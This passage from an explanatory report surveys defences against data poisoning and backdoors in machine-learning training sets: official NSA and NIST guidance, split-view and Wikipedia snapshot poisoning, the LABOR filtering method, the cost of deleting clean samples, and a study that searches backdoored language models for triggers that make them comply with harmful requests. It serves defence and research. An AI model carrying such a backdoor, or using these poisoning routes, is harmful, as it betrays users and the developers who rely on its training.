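| Test of the resulting model | Many test inputs for each behaviour | Triggers and behaviours that the inspector thinks to test | Everything else |

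The inspector should count duplicates before deleting them, because an unusual number of copies may be the only sign of an attack.

Inspection takes much longer when it involves a model. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* estimates that a thorough analysis of millions of samples can take hours to days, especially with methods that trace each sample's influence on training.

Human review is practical only after other checks have reduced the number of samples to read. At ten seconds per sample, reviewing the 10,098 flagged samples in the first example would take 28 hours, compared with about 2,800 hours for the full million.

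Retraining on the filtered data shows whether the filter removed enough. In the side-by-side tests, the best filter reduced average attack success to below 1%, but other filters left many backdoors working. A developer who can't afford to train a very large model twice could train a smaller one on the cleaned data, although the two models might not learn the trigger equally well.

Developers need to repeat these checks whenever they add data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes real poisoning attacks on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from new data after release. An inspector should also run the counts on all the data collected so far, because five poisoned samples in each of 20 monthly batches may stand out only in the total.

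### What official guidance recommends

The most detailed official advice on these checks is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It focuses mainly on where data comes from. It recommends that developers record the origin of all data in a signed log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and that whoever revises a dataset sign the new version.

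Downloaded data should also pass a hash check. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The dataset's publisher lists a hash for each file, and the developer recalculates it after downloading and discards any file whose hash doesn't match.

A hash check protects against *split-view poisoning*. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the websites no longer belong to their original owners. Anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture there. According to the NSA and its partners, controlling enough addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and sometimes only $60. A hash check catches every such replacement, but it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed again, so the developer loses some harmless data.

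Hashes don't help if the poison was there when the publisher calculated them. Wikipedia, for example, publishes copies twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make changes just before a copy is made and have them included before editors notice. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It recommends that publishers copy pages in random order or freeze changes long enough for a review, but warns that reviewers may miss subtle changes.

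Data collected directly from the web has no earlier trusted version to compare it with. For such data, the guidance suggests accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would make an attack more expensive but would also exclude anything published in only one place. The guidance advises organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it for now.

The NSA and its partners also recommend removing near-duplicates, looking for anomalies, and cleaning the data before every training run. They call filtering data at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and don't prescribe a method for it, but they want developers to provide test results that show how well their filters work.

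Two pieces of the advice are doubtful for backdoors. One is to add clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned samples, but more clean data did not stop the attack in the pretraining experiments. The other is to treat an abrupt change in accuracy as a likely sign of an attack, but a backdoor usually leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

In its 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST explains that statistical filters work better when a relatively large share of the data is poisoned and less well against stealthy attacks. It adds that finding poison in a very large training set may be very difficult. NIST concludes that attackers face a trade-off between success and detectability, but that trade-off is weaker if a few hundred poisoned samples are enough for an attack to succeed in a dataset of any size.

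NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents.

The NSA and its partners also published guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026 that lists data poisoning among the risks, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the guidance is also meant to help buyers decide what to ask vendors. This is useful for companies that buy finished models, since they often can't inspect the training data themselves.

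### Using people to name groups of pictures

People are bad at spotting faint triggers, but they can easily tell a dog from an aeroplane. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, use this ability in a method called LABOR, which needs no clean reference set:

1. The inspector trains a classifier on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. An algorithm groups the same samples without seeing their labels, making as many groups as there are classes.
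3. A person looks at a few samples from each group and names it after the class that most of them belong to.
4. The inspector removes every sample for which the classifier's answer differs from the name of its group.

The grouping algorithm doesn't use labels, so it should put an image of a dog with a white square and the label "aeroplane" in the dog group. The classifier has learned the trigger and classifies the image as an aeroplane, which doesn't match the group.

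Luo and colleagues calculated how many samples a person needs to check. If 80% of a group belongs to the right class, the chance that a majority of 15 random samples does is

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{15-k} \approx 0.996.$$

For ten groups, this means 150 checks and about a 96% chance that the right class will have a clear majority in all ten. But Luo and colleagues didn't test this step with reviewers, and some groups will be more mixed than others. If only 55% of a group belongs to the right class, the chance falls to 65% for that group. An inspector who names a group wrongly could delete most of a class.

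The table shows results from five of the tests. The last two columns give the values before and after cleaning.

| Data and trigger | Poisoned samples | Samples removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white square | 500 | 5,253 | 99.67% / 11.70% | 93.01% / 92.70% |
| CIFAR-10, slight distortion | 5,000 | 5,327 | 99.32% / 10.13% | 93.98% / 93.07% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, faint noise | 10,000 | 28,579 | 93.27% / 12.35% | 85.07% / 83.69% |
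| Film reviews, inserted words | 250 | 576 | 92.59% / 7.83% | 90.26% / 88.57% |
| Spoken digits, background noise | 1,000 | 1,473 | 99.16% / 10.35% | 86.43% / 86.27% |

LABOR greatly weakened every attack, but it also removed many clean pictures. In the first test, it removed at least 4,753 clean pictures, or about 10% of all the clean ones. In the ImageNet test, it removed at least 21% of them. A person could reduce this loss by looking at the removed pictures and restoring those with correct labels. For the 5,253 pictures removed in the first test, this would take about seven hours at five seconds each.

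Luo and colleagues describe an attack success rate of about 10% as close to random guessing. That may be true with ten classes if their test included real members of the target class. On ImageNet data with 200 classes, random guessing would give 0.5%, so a rate of 12.35% means the backdoor partly survived.

They also don't report how many of the removed samples were poisoned, and some of the totals are hard to explain. Their grouping of the film reviews was 86% accurate, which would put about 3,400 of the 25,000 reviews in the wrong group, yet LABOR removed only 576. In another test, they relabelled 5,000 pictures across all ten CIFAR-10 classes. LABOR removed 4,732 pictures, so at least 268 poisoned ones must have remained, yet attack success fell from 61.84% to 9.61%.

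LABOR doesn't work against clean-label poison, because the classifier's answer matches the name of the group. Luo and colleagues suggest combining LABOR with ASSET for such attacks.

### What deletion costs

Clean samples that a detector wrongly flags are often unusual, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that deleting them can make a dataset less diverse.

A low overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate among rare cases. Suppose a set of 100,000 clean skin photographs includes 1,000 of a rare condition. If a detector wrongly flags 300 of these and 700 of the other 99,000, its overall false positive rate is only 1%, but deleting the flagged photographs would remove 30% of those showing the rare condition.

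As with the biplanes, overall accuracy would hardly show the damage. If the model's accuracy on the rare condition then fell from 80% to 60%, its overall accuracy on a test set with the same mix would fall by only 0.2 percentage points. Checking each group separately would reveal the loss, but the inspector has to know which examples belong to each group.

Text filters could cause similar losses. A filter that removes improbable text would probably remove a larger share of the writing in dialects and rare languages, because language models are trained on less of it.

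Losing clean examples also matters more when a dataset is small. Luo and colleagues tested LABOR on CT scans from patients with and without COVID-19, after poisoning ten of the scans. The method removed 29 scans, at least 19 of which were clean, and the new model's accuracy was 89.57%, compared with 91.20% before. The margin of error was 1.17 percentage points, so the true loss could be small.

An inspector can send flagged samples from small groups to a specialist or collect trusted replacements, instead of deleting every flagged sample. Storing deleted samples separately from the training data lets the inspector restore any that were flagged by mistake, and look for the attacker's other samples if someone later discovers the backdoor. NIST describes *poison forensics*, a technique that traces a known attack to the training samples that caused it. The NSA and its partners advise against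 storing suspicious data, but a separate archive that no training program can read should avoid most of the risk.

### Testing the finished model

A test of the finished model can reveal a backdoor that every data check missed, but it is difficult to find an input that activates the backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, to measure how well a defender can find such an input. Depending on the attack, the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, classify harmful requests as safe, write in a negative tone, or disparage a particular person.

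The defender in these tests had the model's parameters and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean version of the model. The most successful method was a simple search. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often each one produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

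These results are better than a real defender could expect, because the list always contained the trigger and the search put it in the same position as in training. The Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any given token only about 19% of the time. Even the smaller search takes 3.6 million model responses, and trying every pair of tokens from the list would take about 86 billion.

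Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that use the model's parameters to construct a trigger step by step. None recovered the planted trigger. The methods instead produced *jailbreaks*, texts that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

Jailbreaks can also make a trigger hard to identify in the simple search. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% of the random candidates made the model classify harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was meaningless. In another test on a model of that size, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. The defender would have good reason not to use it, but wouldn't know whether anyone had planted a backdoor.

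To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how strongly changes to the input alter the link between the model's parameters and a behaviour such as refusing. Write *σ*₁(*x*) for this measure on an input *x*. Each candidate *c* gets the score

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma_1(x)}.$$

A planted trigger tends to bypass the usual refusal process, which lowers the score. Keeping only candidates that scored 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. But the method section gives a threshold of 0.70, so 0.80 may suit these models better than new ones.

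A search for single tokens doesn't work when the trigger is a subject or a style. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on various phrases for Joe Biden, and one model also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. This broader reaction makes the backdoor easier to notice, but it reveals only the general subject. In the attack on a particular person, any discussion of that person activates the backdoor, so the defender has to think to ask about them.

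A developer who still has the training data can do this search with much less computation by using raw statistics to draw up a short list of suspicious words, as in the experiments with film reviews. Testing 100 candidates on 150 prompts takes only 15,000 responses, and the list can include whole phrases. Testing can also show how a candidate affects the model. A word that is unusually common under one label may be harmless, but if it makes the model comply with harmful requests, it is a problem whether or not an attacker put it there.

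The developer still has to choose which behaviours to test. A model that passes every test for harmful requests might still have a backdoor that makes it insert errors into code. NIST therefore suggests treating a model as an untrusted part of a larger system and limiting the damage its output can do. For example, a company could let a model prepare payments but require a person to approve them.
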